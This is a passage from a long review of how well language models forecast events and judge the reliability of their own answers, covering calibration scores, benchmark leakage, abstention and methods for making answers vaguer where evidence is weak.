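Opus was therefore worse at telling the later events apart but better at choosing probabilities that matched its limited information. Its resolution fell from 21% of the maximum to 16%, so the different base rate does not explain the whole loss. A plausible explanation is that Opus had read about some of the earlier events and had to hedge on the later ones. The average correlation between the four Claude models' errors also rose from 0.53 to 0.75, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models were hedging towards similar base rates. The pattern is uncertain, because the two periods had different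 questions and their confidence intervals overlap for both terms.

The study's cutoff date is too early for three of the four Claude models, which have later training cutoffs. Sonnet 4.6 answered 1,152 later markets, and about 480 of them had resolved before its own cutoff in January 2026. The Opus models had few such markets. The study also measures skill against one base rate for all nine subjects, so some of the measured skill may be knowledge of which kinds of market usually resolve to "yes". It does not compare the models with market prices, and all six models are now old.

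Li and colleagues describe an earlier test, Lukas Nel's KalshiBench (2025), which used 300 questions from the betting site Kalshi. The leading models of the time were systematically overconfident, and most scored worse than if they had always forecast the base rate. By Murphy's identity, the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, must have been larger than the resolution term for those models. Opus did better on the Polymarket questions, where its resolution was nearly three times its reliability term after the cutoff.

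### What search adds

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested newer models with and without search. They posed 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026. One was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. With search, a model could look up anything published before that date. The table gives the Brier Index:

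| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Search improved every model's score, and the models that read the most gained the most. Kimi K3, one of the two that read the most, gained 5.8 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Even GPT-6 Astra's score with search corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.173, which is 31% lower than the score from always forecasting 50%. Its improvement over always forecasting the base rate can't be more than 31%, and would be less if yes and no outcomes weren't equally common.

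With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar total scores but different calibration. Their expected calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110, respectively, where lower is better. The reliability term is at least the square of this error, so it was at least 0.003 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.012 for Opus 5.5. These minimums differ by about as much as the two models' Brier scores, so the models may be about equally good at telling events apart. Search improved calibration for every model except Qwen3.6-35B, one of the eight tested. Its calibration worsened but its total score improved, which suggests that its resolution rose.

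*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026) also found that evidence mattered more than extra reasoning. Models answered 58.7% of questions correctly from memory, 56.6% when they first reasoned through a chain of causes, and 68.8% when they could search articles published before the forecast date. These figures are accuracy rather than probability scores, so they don't separate calibration from discrimination.

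Finding evidence doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an information gap, which arises when a system fails to find evidence, and a reporting gap, which arises when its probability doesn't fit the evidence it found. The reporting gap seems substantial. In Chi and colleagues' search condition, about 64% of the sources behind correct answers were relevant, compared with 62% behind wrong answers.

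Wang and colleagues counted the questions on which the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Search improved the average to better than 0.25 on 41 questions and made it worse than 0.25 on 11. On another 76, the average was worse than 0.25 with or without search. In one case, several models relied on a launch window that had circulated on social media instead of a newer official statement. Wang and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to how specific a report is than to who issued it and when. In another case, box-office forecasters had all overestimated a film's opening, and the models adopted the same mistaken consensus after searching.

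### Against market prices

Wang and colleagues could compare the models with Polymarket on 54 questions. Without search, every model scored below the market price. With search, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. The largest lead is roughly 0.02 in Brier score, and 54 questions are far too few to confirm a lead that small.

Other tests have been less favourable. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) describes four AI agents that forecast the tournament's 104 matches. Their predictions were similar and did not beat the betting market, though their calibration differed sharply. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average forecast of many models had about twice the market's Brier score. An earlier crowd of models had matched a human crowd, but those humans were volunteers who each answered once.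 Market traders bet repeatedly and react to news and each other, so they are much harder to match.

Most entrants, including the superforecasters, saw the market's price with each of ForecastBench's market questions, so a good score may come from copying it. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeated the price would have had a Brier Index of about 70.9 on 11 August. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than that and Cassi's system 5.7 points higher, but three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the price would have. The institute's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by repeating it unchanged.

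A stricter comparison used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the question. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than this price. Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 in Brier score, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. Each lead would be statistically significant as a single test, but neither is after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that the correction is too harsh for these two, because other people had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it was already leading on largely the same questions.

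Comparing the index over time can also mislead. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, adds the market's average score over the whole pool of questions, and converts the result to the index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave the superforecasters' index as 80.3 in April, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market was still 0.017. It fell because the market's average Brier score rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved.

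### How leaks and memory can pass for skill

A model that already knows an outcome can give it a high probability and appear to have forecast it. In a test by Chi and colleagues, GPT-5.4, answering from memory, got 69.2% of 120 questions right. When they removed every question that had opened before the model's training cutoff, its accuracy on the remaining 55 was 52.7%. Those questions may also have been harder, and the 52.7% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. But the accuracy of the two DeepSeek models in the test also fell, by 7 to 11 points.

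Memory made less difference on the Polymarket questions. Claude models scored about the same before and after the cutoff, perhaps because few people write about a minor market once it closes. Results on heavily traded markets, which probably get more coverage, did show signs of memory. Before the cutoff, Sonnet 4.5 had a lower (better) Brier score on the most traded third of markets than on the least traded third. After the cutoff, its score on the most traded third was 0.019 worse.

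Search creates a different leak in tests based on past events. A page with an old date may contain text that someone added later, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened afterwards. Wang and colleagues limited this by combining live web search with an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before the forecast date. A second model removed live search results that contained later information or had unclear dates. It was given neither the question nor the answer, so it couldn't favour pages that pointed to the right outcome. It removed 16% of pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 that contained later information but had passed the ordinary check. The archive alone gave about four fifths of the gain from search, so leaks on the live web can't explain most of that gain.

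Even rare leaks could matter when an agent reads many search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses AIA Forecaster, a system that had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, so an agent that looked at 60 results per question would see about one leak per question on average. They also tested the system on 64 markets that were still open, which ruled out leaks, but said this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

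The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Questions written from news articles that report the outcomes may contain clues in their wording. Wang and colleagues note that, before editing, more than 40% of the questions selected for Chandak and colleagues' training set contained the answer. Another test, Hindcast, keeps only markets on which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. This leaves out cases in which the majority was wrong, so a model can do well by following the majority. Wang and colleagues chose events from calendars, news and markets that were available before the forecast date, though they acknowledge that some of their questions were written with the outcomes visible.

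Easy questions can make a forecaster look more skilled than it is, even if no answers have leaked. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so almost anyone could get a low (good) Brier score on them. Subtracting the market's score from the forecaster's removes most of that advantage.

Asking about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do, is the most secure way to prevent a model from using leaked or memorized outcomes. But researchers have to wait for the results, and later models can't take the same test fairly once the outcomes are public. Tests on past events give immediate results and let researchers repeat an experiment under different conditions, so they are better for finding out why a system succeeds or fails than for establishing that it forecasts as well as human experts.

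### Forecasting numbers

Yes-or-no questions fix the level of detail in advance. Numerical questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, let forecasters show how precisely they can answer. On Metaculus, forecasters answer these questions by spreading probability over the possible values. The winning bot in spring 2026 built its forecasts from percentiles and could add spikes of probability at particular values.

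The bots did best on numerical questions in that tournament. Metaculus reports that the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 numerical questions but lost by 2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had lost on numerical questions by 23.2 points. Metaculus warns against giving these comparisons much weight because the samples are small. ForecastBench has so far included only questions about the probability of single events, but planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026.

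## Do language models know which of their answers are right?

When a model answers a factual question or attempts a proof, the uncertainty is about its own performance rather than an outside event such as an election. Models can judge to some extent whether their answers are right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed tests of factual question answering and found that models usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But models often state probabilities that are far too high, and a model that can recognise a bad answer may still give it.

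### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the number is just more generated text. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

Researchers who can see a model's internal calculations have another option. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ask a model whether it knows the answer to a question, then calculate its confidence as

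P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The probability a model gives to the exact wording of its answer is a less convenient measure of confidence, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one city may split it between "London" and "It was London".

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so this method would put its confidence in each date at about 33%.

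The three methods can disagree because they measure different things. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which can also make the methods disagree. Yona and colleagues' 2026 review cites evidence that this further training makes models more overconfident. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which, for models trained this way, stated confidence was a better guide than token probabilities to whether an answer was right.

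### Useful rankings with inflated probabilities

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. In August 2026, the researchers asked the model to list 100 problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87 (10.3%), after giving them an average probability of 61.7%.

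| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time and the 0.093 from always stating the base rate. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, so the model usually gave a higher probability to a problem it solved than to one it didn't. Applying Murphy's formula to the five groups gives a reliability term of 0.267, resolution of 0.010 and uncertainty of 0.093, so most of the score comes from inflated probabilities.

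The ranking could still save a mathematician time. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five (7%) of the other 70. Temperature scaling alone would not make the probabilities usable, because it leaves any forecast of 50% or more at 50% or more. But replacing each group's label with the fraction of its problems the model solved would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.083, slightly better than forecasting the base rate for every problem.

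Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely. By a standard approximation, the AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the lower end is close to chance. With five groups and 87 problems, chance alone would also produce a resolution of about 0.004. Some of the problems were linked, since one argument settled two of them and another settled three.

The overconfidence is much too large to be bad luck, but part of it probably comes from how the model chose the problems. Anyone whose estimates contain random errors, and who picks the problems that look most solvable, will pick too many whose chances they overestimated. The model might have been less overconfident about a list someone else had chosen.

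### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to tell whether its answer is right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, including coding, physics and reading comprehension. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven scales: confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals.

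Low effort and high ability were usually better signs of a right answer than high confidence, while the last three scales added little. Using each model's best scale instead of confidence raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Some of that gain comes from picking the best scale after seeing the results. Asking about confidence more carefully can also close the gap. When GPT-5.2 mini gave its four best guesses with a confidence for each, its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.89 on a subset of the tasks, the same as its ability ratings.

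Effort was the best guide on most reasoning tasks, and ability and confidence were better on factual recall. This is plausible because recalling a wrong date doesn't necessarily take more effort than recalling a right one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also applied Murphy's split. Averaged across models, effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution. Confidence had reasonable resolution but a much higher calibration error.

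The calibration result is hard to interpret because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 isn't a probability. The researchers rescaled the ratings to use them as probabilities, and a scale can look calibrated just because its rescaled values are close to the average success rate. They found that this explained the low calibration error of the pleasantness ratings. The resolution result is more trustworthy because resolution doesn't depend on the values assigned to the ratings.

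In another test, on hard questions, models could decline to answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to answer every question, 28% of its answers were right. When it could decline, 32% of the answers it gave were right, rising to 39% if it first considered how much effort a question would take. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed between 52% and 53% in all three conditions. Its ratings before answering were informative, but it did not use them to decline the questions it was likely to get wrong.

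### Stated confidence on factual questions

ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished questions, each with four options. They cover spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models and one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

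| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| Random guesses, each given 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The Brier score rewards right answers as well as calibration, though ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat it as a measure of calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 83% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 83% confidence every time. Its skill relative to that reference was 0.28. The volunteer got about 70% right and had a skill of about 0.5, so the volunteer's confidence was much more informative than Gemini's, even though their Brier scores were nearly equal.

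Part of the volunteer's skill came from knowing which kinds of question were hard. Giving each answer the volunteer's success rate for its category would have scored about 0.157. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in live quiz contests, where the humans were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

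Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a leaderboard for a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. It reports a calibration error, the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Squaring this figure gives approximately the reliability term. An encyclopedia article, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale's results as of 1 May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error squared | Uncertainty |
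|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Resolution can't be larger than uncertainty, and for Gemini and Muse Spark the squared error is larger than both. Each model would therefore have scored better by giving its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, no matter how well its stated confidence ranked its answers.

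When the test was new, models typically answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80%. By late 2026, the leading entry answered 54.8% correctly and had a calibration error of 39%. Calibration error can fall like this without any improvement in self-knowledge. A model that always says it is 95% confident has an error of 85% when it gets a tenth of the questions right and 45% when it gets half right. Stronger evidence that models differ in self-knowledge comes from two entries that both got about 46.5% right but had calibration errors of 20% and 51%, a difference that accuracy can't explain.

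The test probably makes models look more overconfident than they generally are, because it includes only questions that several leading models of the time had failed. On one biology benchmark, frontier models were underconfident.

### Declining to answer

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October, tests factual knowledge without asking for probabilities. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer has no effect. The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

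The table below shows the underlying percentages, calculated from the published figures. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test. "Declined" includes partly right answers.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that were right |
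|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 43% | 33% | 24% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54% | 40% | 6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Opus 4.5 declined about four times as many questions as Gemini 3 Pro, but the answers it gave were no more accurate than Gemini's. It may have been able to answer fewer of the questions, or it may have declined questions it would have answered correctly.

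Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but on about 70% of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon did so on only 11% and had the best net score, 54 against Fable's 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was no higher than Fable's, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

Models showed a similar trade-off in 2025 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Yona and colleagues' review shows that most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while models that made fewer errors also gave fewer right answers.

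### Ranges for numerical estimates

A model can also express confidence by giving a range. In October 2025, *LLMs are Overconfident* introduced FermiEval, a test in which models give rough estimates of quantities and ranges that should contain the true value with a given probability. As the requested probability increased, the share of ranges that contained the true value often levelled off well below it.

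The paper's explanation is that models behave as if part of the range of possible values didn't exist. Suppose a model assigns probability only to the middle 70% of the possible values. If it assigns that probability in the right proportions, its 80% ranges will contain the true value 56% of the time and its 99% ranges only 69% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level can't raise the figure above 70%.

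The researchers corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, a method that uses questions with known answers to work out how much to widen the ranges. This can bring coverage up to the target on similar questions. But widening every range by the same factor doesn't show which estimates are more trustworthy.

### When wrong answers cost nine points

Kalai and colleagues blame bluffing partly on tests that never deduct points for wrong answers. In October 2026, Yang and Wang tried announcing a large penalty for wrong answers (*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*). The right response to some of their engineering problems was "cannot solve", because the problems described something impossible, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load or a turbine disk spinning faster than its bursting speed.

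In one version of the prompt, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost nine, and "cannot solve" scored zero. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is better than "cannot solve" only if p is above 90%.

Some models rejected many more impossible disks under the penalty. Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 under the ordinary prompt to rejecting all 18, and Opus 5 went from 9 to 18. Neither rejected any solvable disks. Only the change for Opus 4.8 was statistically significant after correcting for 40 comparisons.

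Claude Haiku 5.5 became too cautious, declining 16 of 20 solvable beams, though caution made some sense under the scoring rule. Haiku had solved only 14 of the 20 under the ordinary prompt. If its other six answers had been wrong, answering all 20 would have earned 14 − 54 = −40 points, while declining them all would have earned zero. To score above zero, it had to recognise which of its answers were right.

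These results don't establish that the models responded to the penalty, because the prompt also drew attention to the option of declining. A model that responded to the penalty should decline more often when the penalty for an error is nine points than when it is two, but Yang and Wang used only one penalty.

Asking a simpler question also had a large effect. On a new set of designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible ones when it had to provide a full set of calculations. Ten of those 21 replies stated that the load or speed was above the limit but still labelled the problem "solved". When Yang and Wang asked only whether each design was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and made no errors on the solvable ones.

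Poor self-knowledge can't explain those ten replies, because the relevant fact was already in the text. The newer models Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol did better, each rejecting all 70 impossible designs in the original tests without any penalty or warning.

### More knowledge or better self-knowledge?

In their 2026 review, Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, rather than by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They also conjecture that getting better at this recognition may be inherently difficult.

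They simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining the questions it was least certain about, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. The share of right answers withheld fell below 5% only when the AUROC was at least 0.95, higher than any they found reported for this kind of task.

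One proposal is for models to keep answering but hedge in proportion to their internal confidence, which would preserve correct answers that are lost when models decline to answer. Models could also give less detailed answers. Hedging can't help when a model is consistently wrong, because its internal confidence is then high too.

Park and colleagues provide evidence that self-knowledge can improve. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Keeping the conversations separate prevented a model from simply defending an answer it had just given. The table shows how often each model said it knew the answer, calculated from their results:

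| Model | Said yes when its answer was right | Said yes when its answer was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

The last column measures discrimination. It converts the two percentages to positions on a standard bell curve and takes the distance between them, so zero means no discrimination. Gemini's self-reports matched its results on 91% of questions, more than any other model's, but only because its answers were nearly always right and its self-reports were nearly always "yes".

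Park and colleagues trained a model by making many copies of it with small random changes and moving it towards the copies that scored the most points. A copy scored one point for a right answer and another for correctly saying whether it knew the answer, so it couldn't gain by answering wrongly on purpose and then saying it didn't know.

The method raised d′ in all five small models tested. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell from 43% to 42%, so new knowledge can't explain the gain. The improvement also carried over to other question sets, other languages and invented facts that the researchers had taught the model beforehand.

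These results show that self-knowledge can improve, but they also fit Yona and colleagues' estimate of how good it usually is. If confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. After training, the small models had a d′ between 0.89 and 1.02, about the same as the commercial models, though Qwen2.5 3B scored slightly higher than any commercial model.

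This limit may arise partly because models judge familiarity instead of checking the fact itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case study in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar person or thing appeared separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. Such a model could recognise a name and claim to know the person's birth date when it doesn't. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that deployed models also don't know what is distinctive about their own behaviour, though training might teach them.

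The AA-Omniscience results are mixed evidence for Yona and colleagues' account. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1, right answers rose by 25 percentage points and wrong answers fell by 11, which mostly fits the account. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, right answers rose by only about 5 points while wrong answers fell by about 36. The benchmark's questions changed between versions, but v1.1 is harder for most models.

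Carbon's improvement seems too large to come from caution alone. If it would have answered a third of its declined questions correctly, then declining avoided 84% of its potential errors and lost only 17% of its potential right answers. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92 under the same bell-curve assumption. If it would have answered half of them correctly, the AUROC is about 0.86, still just above the range in Yona and colleagues' review. Some of this may come from recognising hard subjects rather than individual gaps in its knowledge, and we would need scores within each subject to distinguish the two.

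## Can a model give only as much detail as it can support?

Researchers can make a language model's answers vaguer where the model is less confident, and more of the answers are then true. How well this works depends on how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are true. Without this adjustment, models tend to give a precise wrong answer even when they could reliably give a vaguer correct one. Yona and colleagues showed this in 2024 with GRANOLA QA, a way of marking answers to factual questions that accepts correct answers at several levels of detail. They had a language model add vaguer correct answers to 12,452 questions, using short descriptions from the database Wikidata. For a person born in Westcliff-on-Sea, "Essex" and "England" also counted as correct.

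The study tested two versions of Google's PaLM 2. Counting vaguer answers as correct raised the models' accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models rarely gave them. The smaller version got half the questions wrong.

Yona and colleagues then tried a method they call decoding with response aggregation (DRAG). The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and a language model looks for the most specific answer consistent with every attempt. It should return "Germany" if the attempts are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, and "I don't know" if the attempts have nothing meaningful in common.

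With DRAG, accepting vaguer answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. The smaller model's error rate fell from 50% to about 36%. Telling the model that it could say "I don't know" reduced errors by about as much, but the model declined to answer up to 20% of questions. With DRAG, it declined only 7% and gave a correct but vaguer answer to about 20%.

The gain was largest for obscure subjects. Some of it may come from guesswork rather than knowledge of the subject, because vaguer answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out, for example, that a Russian-sounding name is enough to suggest that somebody was born in Russia.

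DRAG also needs a model that can combine answers well. When Ellinger and Groh tried it on four newer models, it lowered the two smallest models' accuracy on dates. One of them sometimes repeated text from the prompt instead of combining the answers.

### Editing an answer claim by claim

A paragraph usually mixes claims that deserve different amounts of detail. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, describe a method that edits each claim separately, which they call compositional selective specificity. It has four steps:

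1. Split a draft answer into claims.
2. Write one vaguer version of each claim.
3. Score how well the available evidence supports each version.
4. Keep the original if its score is high enough. Otherwise use the vaguer version if that scores high enough, and delete the claim if neither does.

If the evidence confirms that two countries signed an agreement in Geneva but does not confirm the year given in the draft, the method should keep Geneva and drop the year.

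They measure the result with a utility score:

utility = (supported original claims + 0.6 × supported vaguer claims − unsupported claims) / number of claims in the draft.

A deleted claim scores zero. The method uses two thresholds, one for original claims and one for vaguer versions. Among the pairs that keep the share of unsupported claims below 10%, with 95% confidence, it uses the one with the highest utility on a separate set of answers. Only 7.7% of the claims in the unedited drafts lacked support, so this limit probably made little difference, and the utility formula seems to have determined the thresholds in practice.

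The main test used drafts by GPT-5.4 for all 2,280 prompts in LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. The drafts contained 11,705 claims.

| Method | Claims left | Supported | Detail kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited drafts | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete weak claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
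| Coarsen or delete, preset thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarsen or delete, fitted thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |
| Perfect choice for every claim | 11,056 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

The full method raised utility by 0.067, but simply deleting weak claims raised it by 0.056. Coarsening added so little because, according to the published totals, the method with fitted thresholds kept about as many original claims as deletion did and added only about 260 vaguer ones, about 245 of them supported.

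The weight of 0.6 is a choice, and it applies equally to a vaguer claim that drops only the day from a date and one that drops nearly everything. Coarsening's lead over deletion would have been about 0.02 if the same vaguer claims had counted in full, and about 0.005 with a weight of 0.3. Coarsening therefore beats deletion under almost any weight, but only slightly on these drafts.

A better judge of evidence wouldn't change this much. About 900 of the original claims lacked support, and even a perfect judge could replace only about 250 of them with a vaguer version that had support. For the rest, the single vaguer version available was also unsupported. A method that proposed several versions of each claim might find supported versions of more of them.

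The method can also remove too much detail. With the preset thresholds, it made about 2,100 claims less specific, though most of them needed no change. Nearly all the claims in the edited drafts were supported, but utility was barely higher than for the unedited drafts.

Here, a claim counts as "supported" if the evidence supplied with the prompt backs it up, even if that evidence is wrong. A true claim that the evidence doesn't mention counts as unsupported.

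### A guarantee of accuracy but not of detail

Huang and colleagues describe their thresholds as a cautious rule rather than a full statistical guarantee, because they used the same data to compare the candidate thresholds and to check them. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* does offer a guarantee. Its method first collects 100 answers to a question from a small model, Llama 3 8B, and groups those that mean the same thing. It then takes the most common answer and adds others until the set covers a chosen share of the 100. It adds the most similar answers first, which makes the set easier to describe. For example, if the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.

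GPT-4o then writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest. In the prompt's example, somebody thinks the best footballer of all time could be Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff. The vaguer claim is that the best player comes from South America.

The remaining choice is what share of the answers to cover. A larger share gives vaguer claims, which are more often true. The method chooses the share with Learn-Then-Test, which tries each setting on questions with known answers and keeps it only if the results would be very unlikely if the true error rate were too high. Suppose the aim is an error rate of at most 20%, and one setting produces 170 errors on 1,000 questions. If the true error rate were 20%, so few errors would occur only about 1% of the time, so the setting passes. Trying many settings requires a stricter test, because one of them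 could pass by luck.

The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the selected setting's average error rate on new questions will be no higher than the target. The guarantee holds only if the new questions come from the same source as the test questions. It covers the average over many questions, so the error rate could be much higher on one topic than on another. It also depends on the grader, because an error is whatever the grader marks as wrong.

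In the experiments, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range for both question sets. On SimpleQA it was close to the lower limit, so the method had not made its answers much vaguer than the target required.

The guarantee sets no minimum for detail. The grader's instructions count "Something" as correct when the answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" as correct for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. Such answers can never be wrong, so a method could meet any accuracy target by giving only answers like these. The experiments measured accuracy but not how much detail the answers kept.

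Examples from a further experiment give some idea of the loss. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the rewritten claims, then asked it to rewrite new claims until it was "somewhat confident" or "confident" that they were true:

| Original claim | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
|---|---|---|
| The United States was founded on 4 July 1776 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | Unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
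| Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals | He played between 0 and 143 | He played a positive number |
| Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994 | He was born in 1994 | He was born on an uncommon date for a birthday |
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | He died between the 1960s and 2000 | The date of his death is uncertain or unknown |

The model left the familiar fact alone and made obscure ones vaguer, as intended. But the claim about Rackemann kept almost no content. The original claims about Díaz and Imai don't imply the last versions, so those versions aren't vaguer forms of the originals. If historians know when Imai died, the final version is false, even though it was meant to be safer. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover these rewrites, because the claims came from biographies rather than from the questions used to set the thresholds.

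### Editing with the model's own confidence

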